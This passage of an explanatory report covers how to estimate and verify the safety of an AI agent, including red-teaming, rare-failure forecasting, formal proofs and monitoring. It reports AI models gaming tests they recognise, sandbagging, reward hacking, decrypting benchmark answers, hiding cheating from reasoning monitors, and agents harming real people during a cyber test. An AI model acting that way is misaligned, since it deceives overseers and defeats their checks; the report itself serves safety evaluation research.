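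In a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Strigini defends the RAND conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. He adds that the calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same.

### Why AI makes it harder

With AI, some users try to make the system fail. A prompt that defeats the safeguards may appear in only one in a billion ordinary requests, but someone who finds it can use it every time and can publish it. Even innocent rewording can change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small open-weight model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one rewording of the question, the chance was 19%.

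An attacker can also ask the same question many times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, another small model. When it answered each question once, giving its most likely response, 1.6% of the questions produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74% had produced at least one.

Ordinary customers also make it hard to predict failure rates from tests, because they don't use a system the way testers do. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability in one setting can't be converted into a figure for another. A model's clean record in answering students' questions is little evidence of how it will handle a bank's invoices.

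The tests may also not be independent. Suppose the tester made the 3,000 tasks by changing the names and amounts in 30 scenarios. If every version of a scenario gives the same result, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the results give no bound on its failure rate in use.

Independence also matters when a developer combines safeguards. If a model breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses one violation in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and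 Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. A prompt that fools a model may also fool a monitor built from a similar model.

Finally, the count of tests without a failure restarts with each new version. Fixing one fault can introduce another, so Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time. Similarly, retraining a model to stop one bad behaviour may change others, so the tests that the old weights passed no longer apply directly.

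### Searching for failures

Testers can search for failures, as red-teamers do, instead of sampling at random, and a skilled search that finds nothing can provide as much evidence as thousands of random tests. Kaur imagines a team that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If that team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptably safe rise ninefold. Matching that evidence would take about 4,400 random prompts if an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000. But if the team would break nearly every model, safe or unsafe, its failure to break one is weak evidence of safety. The percentages are illustrative, and measuring them for a real team would require a supply of models already known to be safe or unsafe.

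Searching for failures also doesn't directly estimate how often they will happen in use. A team can find failures too rare to matter, or miss common ones because it looked in the wrong place.

Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling to estimate a failure rate from a search for failures. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference. If a particular harmful answer is 1,000 times likelier from the unsafe version, each appearance counts as one-thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would by repeatedly testing the original model. The method requires a reliable grader and access to the weights, which most outsiders lack. It also estimates the risk only for a chosen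 question, so the tester still has to know what people will ask.

For rarer events, researchers are adapting techniques from physics and chemistry, as in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used tiny models of up to four layers and estimated only how often a model would produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word), a much simpler task than estimating how often a frontier model will sabotage a bank. Some existing methods returned zero for events that do happen, and another tended to overestimate.

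### Extrapolating from the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a test was too small to show. A prompt that gets a refusal once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and measure it for each prompt in a test set.

They then convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. A tester with 1,000 prompts can fit that line and extend it to estimate the score of the worst prompt in 100,000.

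The researchers checked such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. In the main test, they predicted the chance that the riskiest prompt would produce a specific harmful answer. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

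These forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six, which Jones and colleagues did not check because generating the prompts would cost too much. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. In actual use, later prompts could differ from the test prompts because an attacker adapts or a new kind of customer arrives. The forecasts would also miss a failure that only a secret phrase triggers, since ordinary prompts might show no sign of it.

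Angell and colleagues later used their own estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, and the forecasts matched well. However, they had made 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions and split the rewordings at random, so the unseen prompts were largely rewordings of questions already in the test set. The result is encouraging for new wording but weak evidence about new subjects.

### Evidence from before the test

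The rule of three does not use anything the bank knew before testing. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which is how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the results. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent breaks the rule once in 1,000 tasks, and a 90% chance that it does so once in a million. After 2,995 clean tests, the chance of the higher rate falls to about 0.6%. If the bank had started at 50%, that chance would fall only to about 5%.

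A good prior can greatly reduce the testing needed, but somebody has to justify it. Littlewood and Strigini show that if testers want a median time to failure of a million hours and will run only 1,000 hours of tests, they must essentially believe that the system already meets that target before they start.

Researchers on driverless cars have tried to make this less prone to overconfidence with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief they can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), this could reduce road testing to a feasible level if confidence in the car is already fairly high.

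With simple safety software, an assessor may be able to argue that the program might have no faults, which greatly reduces the number of tests needed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out this argument for driverless cars because they rely on imperfect machine learning, and the same objection applies to a frontier model. Some methods described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) carry evidence over from one version to the next by assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption can fail with AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, introduced a new misbehaviour called "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores it instead of doing the task as intended.

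### Releasing in stages

Kalra and Paddock concluded that pilot studies might be essential, with rules that change as evidence comes in. Limited deployment has an advantage over testing because the tasks are real.

The bank could start with 100 tasks a day and have someone check the log every evening. After 30 clean days it has 3,000 real tasks and a bound of one violation in 1,000. It then moves to 1,000 tasks a day. After another 30 clean days the bound is one in 11,000, and it moves to 10,000 a day. At both increases, the bound still allows for about one violation a day at the new volume. The bank can accept this only if its limits keep the loss from a single violation small and its staff will notice the violation. Expanding in stages also works only if the agent stays the same and the early tasks resemble the later ones. If the first users are trusted employees, their clean record is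 weak evidence of how the agent will behave with fraudsters.

A developer can estimate how often a new model will misbehave by testing it on conversations users had with an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in those replies with the rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and the predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers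 may be able to reduce.

This is useful evidence about fairly common failures. The study's threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour was about 0.003%. At 2 billion prompts a day, a misbehaviour just below that rate could happen about 60,000 times a day. The study also left out business customers and traffic from other companies' software, so it wouldn't cover the bank's agent.

Staged release helps least when a single failure would be a catastrophe, or when nobody can undo the release, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. It also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and a person who got help from a model with a weapon has no reason to report it.

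## Can testing be trusted when the model may recognise the test?

The 3,000 clean tasks support a forecast only if the bank's agent behaves the same way in real work as it did in the tests. Suppose it switches off the log once in every 100 tasks it takes to be real, but never in a task it takes to be a test. If it recognises every test, the tester sees 3,000 clean results, while the bank, which runs 10,000 tasks a day, gets about 100 violations a day.

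Partial recognition weakens the evidence less. If the agent recognises 90% of the tests, the other 300 still count, and the tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If it recognises 99%, only 30 count and the chance falls to 26%. When an agent completes n tests without a violation but recognises a share r of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/(n(1 − r)) on its violation rate in work it takes to be real. At 90% recognition, the bank's bound is one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. To use the formula, a tester has to know r, which is hard to measure.

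Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The model may mention it in its reasoning or reply, or it may show up only in the model's internal activity. Recognition doesn't by itself invalidate a test, because the model may still behave as it otherwise would, just as office workers who know an alarm is a drill may still leave the building as they would in a fire. cheema uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

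Recognising a test becomes harmful when the model changes its behaviour in response, which is called evaluation gaming. A model might hide bad behaviour this way, or deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The term "evaluation gaming" comes from *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts.

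Recognising the test can also raise a model's score. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### How often models recognise tests

The 43% figure given earlier for Mythos 5.2 comes from Anthropic's automated audits, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. By this measure, cheema reports, the share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

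The rise is worrying, but none of these percentages can serve as r in the formula, because they don't distinguish a model that reworded a refusal from one that decided not to steal. A verifier would also need the same measurement on real work, because an agent that suspects a test in 40% of its ordinary tasks may behave much the same in tests and in real work.

Counting how often a model mentions a test takes less work but is less reliable. *Evaluation Awareness* (hugobowne) reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Digital Applied (2026), a website that analysed the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where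 cheating the grader was a high risk. The model almost never mentioned this awareness, which affected presentation, such as extra hedging, but not the code itself.

Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios that tempted models to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that the model often remarked that it was in a test, so its behaviour there could not be trusted to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

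### Changing what the model believes

An experimenter can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by varying the cues that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot, a scenario designed to elicit misbehaviour. One version of the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without that sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, released months earlier, the rates were 57% and 53%.

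A tester who used only the labelled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. But this result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well, which is different from the model recognising a test unaided.

Across a wider set of honeypots, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and overall it seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Its lower cheating rate on the honeypots was therefore a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere.

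A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a task required. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also found causal evidence that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested and more often when they were unaware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

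Researchers can also suppress a model's recognition of a test through steering, which means finding a pattern of internal activity that accompanies recognition and subtracting it while the model runs. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) as a case where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Comparing a model's behaviour with and without steering is useful to testers, but steering may disturb more than the belief it targets, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect.

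### Audits with a planted flaw

When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody knows whether it missed a flaw. Blind auditing exercises avoid this problem by giving auditors a model in which someone else has planted a flaw.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it predicted its training process would score highly, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using a mixture of internal analysis, probing conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not. This is encouraging, but all four teams examined the same flawed model, so the exercise gives no estimate of how often auditors would wrongly report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

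Sandbagging has proved harder to detect. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten detection methods. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Methods that relied on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models convincingly. Methods that used the models' internal activity looked more promising, but the game didn't test whether they would work on new kinds of sandbagging.

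After further training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models consistently showed their full ability. Some of the honest models improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less to the bank if it only wants to know what an agent can do, because it can get the agent's best score without establishing whether the earlier score was deliberate.

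Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Jordan Taylor, who led the work on *Loss of Oversight*, wrote in a personal comment that auditors can usually find hidden goals that researchers planted in a model, if the model is aware of them. Flaws that a model cannot report on, such as a behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, are usually much harder to catch. A verifier who reports a detection rate should therefore state which kinds of flaw it covers.

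### What may become harder to audit

Taylor describes today's oversight as "Not great, not terrible", and thinks people can usually catch current AI systems that deliberately do something bad. Taylor and colleagues expect oversight to get worse unless developers act. They identify more than twenty ways it could degrade, and rate how likely and how severe each would be in the period before AI fully automates AI research, with "likely" meaning a 55% to 75% chance. These ratings are the team's own judgements, and the experts it interviewed disagreed about several of the main questions, including whether honeypots give meaningful evidence.

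Some problems, such as evaluation gaming, are already visible. Others depend on how developers build future systems. Today's agents mostly store their memories and exchange messages in text, which an auditor can read. Future agents might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep updating their weights between sessions. If the bank's agent updated its weights after each day's work, an audit in March would cover a somewhat different agent from the one working in June.

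AISI's team recommends that developers state which properties of a model their safety claims rely on, and forecast whether those properties will last. Otherwise a safety argument could stop being valid without anyone noticing. A bank could write this into its contract, for example by requiring its supplier to report any change that makes the agent's reasoning less readable.

### Reading the model's reasoning

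A model's chain of thought can reveal an intention that its actions don't. If a model deletes a file, it might be tidying up as usual or trying to hide a mistake, and its reasoning may show which. *Loss of Oversight* calls the chain of thought the most informative signal for monitoring at present, and it can also expose evaluation gaming.

OpenAI already uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the model reads the full record of the agents' sessions, including their reasoning, within 30 minutes of the end of each session. It covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but that figure does not measure how much misbehaviour the monitor detects. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) argues that measuring monitors' performance could show how much monitoring a powerful agent needs.

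The known error rates vary greatly with the task. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints into multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. These are old models, and the task is easy because using a hint takes hardly any reasoning. Nanda suggests in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that a model probably has to write down the intermediate steps for tasks at the limit of its ability. If that is right, a monitor is more likely to catch an elaborate fraud than to catch a single command that switches off the log.

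*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, keeping the same ability but spending more on computing. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also helps.

Training could make this evidence worthless. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and often went on cheating. *Loss of Oversight* therefore recommends that developers keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. The Frontier Model Forum is less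 strict, allowing that future research may favour training on the reasoning even if this makes monitoring less effective.

A new design could remove the evidence of a model's written reasoning altogether. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes "latent reasoning", in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state and leaves no reasoning that people can read. Experts disagree about whether such designs will become dominant. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* proposes that outside evaluators verify how much unwritten reasoning companies' models can do, including models that exist only as internal prototypes. That would give some warning before reading a model's reasoning stopped working as a check.

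### Examining internal activity

The simplest internal method is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Researchers record this activity while the model answers honestly and while it deceives, then train the classifier to distinguish the two. The probe can then run on every task with little computation, even if the model writes no reasoning.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested probes of this kind on an open-weight model. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses. Suppose the bank's agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and deceives someone in one of them. The probe would probably catch that task, but it would also flag about 100 innocent ones, and someone would have to investigate them all. The paper judged the probes'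 performance too weak for a robust defence.

A probe may also fail on a form of deception unlike its training examples, or on a new model whose internal activity is organised differently. Taylor recommends measuring how much concepts inside a model shift during training, because such shifts could make internal methods harder to apply afterwards. More ambitious methods, meant to break a model's activity down into recognisable concepts, are still experimental. Anthropic asks readers of its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) to treat the results as they would a colleague's preliminary experiments.

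Examining a model's internal workings might catch deception that tests of behaviour miss, because a sufficiently capable deceiver could say whatever its testers wanted to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda, who leads a team in interpretability (the study of those internal workings), used to hold this view but argued against it in May 2025. He thinks it holds tests of behaviour to a stricter standard than internal methods. Internal methods also make errors, and researchers have no known right answer to compare the results with. These methods can reveal a mechanism for deception, but they struggle to show that a model has none, because researchers may have missed it.

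In the discussion, a reader proposed a way round this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Nanda replied that this might help if it were possible, but that with current tools, the parts researchers think they understand can still contain things they don't. Another reader doubted that any existing explanation accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

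Nanda's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests, because he was writing about superintelligent systems and a very high standard of reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He also said he had limited confidence in forecasting future research, especially if AI systems do much of it. He considers internal evidence worth having for less powerful systems, and has since told 80,000 Hours that he is "a big convert to probes".

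One of his reasons is that superposition, the mixing of many concepts in the same units of a network, makes it hard to draw confident conclusions. Better tools might one day untangle those concepts, but they would not by themselves make it possible to prove that a harmful mechanism is absent.

### Do the checks fail together?

Nobody proposes relying on only one of these methods. Nanda argues for a portfolio in which internal evidence supplies a "de-correlated signal", whose errors are unrelated to those of the other methods. Even if each method were weak, the bank could gather strong evidence by testing its agent on realistic copies of its own work, running probes and a reasoning monitor during the tests, and continuing to watch the agent after release.

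As with combined safeguards, the strength of several checks together depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of dangerous agents. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same agent 0.8% of the time. If half of each check's misses instead have a common cause that defeats all three, the combined miss rate is about 10%, more than twelve times as high. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

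Different checks probably share some causes of failure. A model that recognises a test may control both its actions and what it writes in its reasoning, so a behavioural test and a reasoning monitor can fail together. Probes should be less exposed to this, but those trained on staged deception may miss real deception where it differs. Monitoring the agent in use avoids the artificiality of tests but doesn't remove the agent's awareness of being watched. Nanda notes that models know someone is probably monitoring their reasoning.

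Other checks are more independent of the model. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber test and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. An alarm on network traffic doesn't depend on what a model writes or on how well anyone understands its internal activity, but it can only detect misbehaviour that produces traffic. In this case, it went off after the harm had begun.

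Researchers could measure the overlap directly by running every check on the same large collection of models with planted flaws and counting how often the checks miss the same flaws. A study of which monitoring methods fail together is among the research Taylor lists as what he would most like to see. AISI's sandbagging game used five models, which is far too few to estimate a joint failure rate of 1%. Even a collection of several hundred models would cover only the flaws researchers thought to plant.

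Until someone does this, a verifier cannot justify multiplying the miss rates of separate checks. The bank can still use the portfolio to find problems, and a warning from any one check is a reason to investigate. If every check finds nothing, the bank should be more confident than after behavioural tests alone, but it cannot reliably quantify how much more. Keeping the log on a system that the agent has no permission to change would be a better safeguard for the log than any of these checks.

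## Can mathematical proof replace testing?

The bank could keep its log on a server that lets the agent add entries but not change old ones. Engineers wrote the server's code and can read it, so they could try to prove that no sequence of requests ever alters an entry, instead of testing thousands of requests. This is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. A proof avoids the limits of sampling because it covers every case, including those a tester would never think of, and it holds whether or not the agent suspects a test.

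Proving something about the agent's own neural network is much harder.

### A proof about a very small network

Suppose the bank uses a tiny network to compare the amount on an invoice, a, with the amount on the purchase order, b, both scaled between 0 and 1. One of the network's two units computes a − b, the other computes b − a, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The network adds their outputs to give a mismatch score. Another program crashes if it receives a score above 1.5, so the bank wants proof that the score can't exceed 1.5.

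A verifier starts by passing the whole range of inputs through the network. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, a − b lies between −1 and 1, and the first unit's result lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's result has the same range, so the score cannot exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation leaves out the fact that the two units can't both be large at once.

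The verifier then considers two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives at most 1, so the score is at most 1. If b is larger, the same is true with the units swapped. These cases cover every possible input, so the score never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

Many real tools work broadly this way, computing bounds and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose. Each unit of this kind is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Much of the research aims to avoid checking most of these cases separately.

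The proof does not establish that the network detects fraud. A forged invoice for exactly the expected amount scores zero. To prove that a network detects fraud, someone would first have to define fraud mathematically. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that anyone who could formalise correctness in this way probably wouldn't need a neural network.

### What researchers can attempt with real networks

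Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 13 tools and more than 3,600 problems. A typical problem is to prove that small changes to an image's pixels cannot change how a network classifies it.

One long-standing set of problems concerns networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). The vision transformers, which share a basic design with language models, had up to 76,000 parameters. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million, and the tools had six hours in total to attempt 18 problems about it. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over 1,000 times as many as the image classifier.

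The proofs claimed in the competition can also be wrong. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claimed proof unless the other tool produces a valid counterexample, so an incorrect proof can be accepted if no other tool finds one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to a boundary may meet the specification on paper and violate it on a real machine. Ladner and colleagues report stricter rules for such cases in 2026, but acknowledge that the rules don't remove the problem.

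Language models also accept far more possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier limited to querying the model would have to try every one in the worst case. Practical proofs therefore cover a restricted set of inputs that a precise rule can describe.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a single behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The proof covers a component the researchers built for the purpose, not the mechanism GPT-2 had learned. It holds only for the inputs they specified, and they found a counterexample outside that set. This is far from a proof that a frontier model won't deceive a customer.

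### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

One way around the difficulty is to prove things about what an AI system proposes to do, rather than about its weights. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. In the version closest to the bank's needs, the agent submits a plan, which is carried out only if it passes a check with three components.

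The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI system took a given action. If the bank's agent schedules payments, the model has to cover account balances, the rules of the payment system and the arrival of incoming money. It can allow for any delay in customer payments between 0 and 60 days instead of predicting each customer's behaviour, but the plan must then be safe for every delay in that range.

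The safety specification uses the world model's terms to define which outcomes are acceptable. The bank might require that the chance of missing a payment in any month stay below one in a million. For systems that affect the public, Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like society to set such limits through collective deliberation.

The verifier then searches for a proof that the plan meets the specification within the world model, and issues the proof as a certificate. Finding a proof can take a huge amount of computing, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. The bank, its regulator and a rival could each run their own checker without trusting the AI that found the proof. Some verifiers give weaker assurance. The paper rates them from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels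 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

The guarantee depends on the world model being right. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps has at least a (1 − ε)^n chance of being safe in reality. With ε at one in 10,000, that minimum is about 90% for a plan of 1,000 steps and 37% for one of 10,000. This is a reason to approve plans for short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring whether the world behaves as the model predicts, and switching to a simpler backup system if it doesn't.

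Mathematical proof is attractive for pre-deployment checks mainly because the checks could be easy to repeat. Building a good world model and specification could take years, but checking each new AI system against them might then take little work.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, originally directed the programme. The plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be released only behind "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

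In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a strand that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so general-purpose models would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the strand's £18 million to building tools for writing and checking proofs.

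ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for AI that controls physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, fast progress had disproved an earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, another of the paper's co-authors, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser.

Ammann acknowledges in the revised *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis (May 2026) that international consensus on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that comes with proofs of its security. Eight projects share £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

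ARIA's programme is founded on proof but still relies on testing. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), its call for proposals for these projects, sets out eight-week cycles that run until the end of November 2027. Each team spends six weeks building and proving a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for review. ARIA includes the red team because a specification may be incomplete or rest on assumptions that fail in use.

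### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson, one of the proposal's most detailed critics, argues that a proof applies to a simplified model, while the harm happens in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had proved that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but the proofs did not cover the landing itself or whether a defective transistor would stop the software. Dickson adds that modelling a physical system well enough would take far more data about its starting state than anyone is likely to collect.

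Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be vague as long as its claims are true. She argues that researchers could rule out a virus infecting people without simulating a whole human body. They could model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This method would also reject some useful gene therapies.

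Ammann accepts more false fails in return for fewer false passes. That may be a good trade for DNA orders, but a model that is cautious enough to be true may rule out nearly every useful plan. One critic, who had attended the workshop where the group drafted the original paper, called the idea "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects would test the idea. ARIA's cancelled round for physical systems might have supplied some of the missing evidence.

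Dickson also understood the proposal to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme, replied that the specification can itself include probabilities, so the aim is to bound the risk. This makes the proposal more plausible, though a bound of one in a million is still only as reliable as the world model used to calculate it.

Another objection is that many of the worst harms are hard to define formally. Dickson doesn't expect anyone to prove that a chatbot will never misinform people. Ammann agrees about chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, but recommends the approach for well-understood settings such as electrical grids and supply chains. Dalrymple and colleagues had already acknowledged that a rule against "harmful" advice would require a very detailed world model.

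Sometimes a narrower specification is enough. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggested in the discussion of Ammann's reply that a biosafety board could list the DNA sequences it considers safe. Engineers would then only have to prove that a synthesis machine cannot make anything else. This works because experts can write the list in advance. Nobody can list every safe answer to a customer's question, so this approach leaves out much of what people use frontier models for.

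Dickson's remaining objection is that, even with a valid proof, a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine on the desk is the one the proof describes, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects. If an AI system runs on a distant company's servers, the buyer has no machine to inspect. Ammann proposes tying the certificate to the system with cryptography, on hardware that resists tampering, but a buyer would still have to trust that hardware. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann lists this as an open challenge, so Dickson's objection stands for now.

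### What AI-written proofs change

In 2026, AI models proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software confirmed many of the results. For formal verification, the main effect is on the labor a proof requires. According to ARIA, the proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a 2,000-line program guarding the bank's log would take nearly six person-years.

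ARIA also cites a 2025 benchmark in which AI models had to write code that provably met each of 12,504 specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27% of those in Lean, a language widely used for mathematical proofs. These results predate the models released in 2026.

The bank doesn't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small checker will reject an invalid one. AI can also help build verification tools. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to write one called Vibecheck in two months, and Ladner and colleagues report that it came second in the 2026 competition. Trust matters more for such tools because an error in one could produce a false proof, so someone has to check the tool or have it issue certificates that others can check.

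Making proofs easier to produce helps most with the software around a model. If the bank proves that no request from the agent's account can alter a log entry, the proof still holds when the supplier replaces the model, however capable the new one is, but the count of clean tests has to restart. Developers could prove similar things about the software that keeps an agent off the internet or limits which files it can open. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked formal verification of security properties, for uses such as preventing unauthorised exfiltration, ninth in importance among their priorities.

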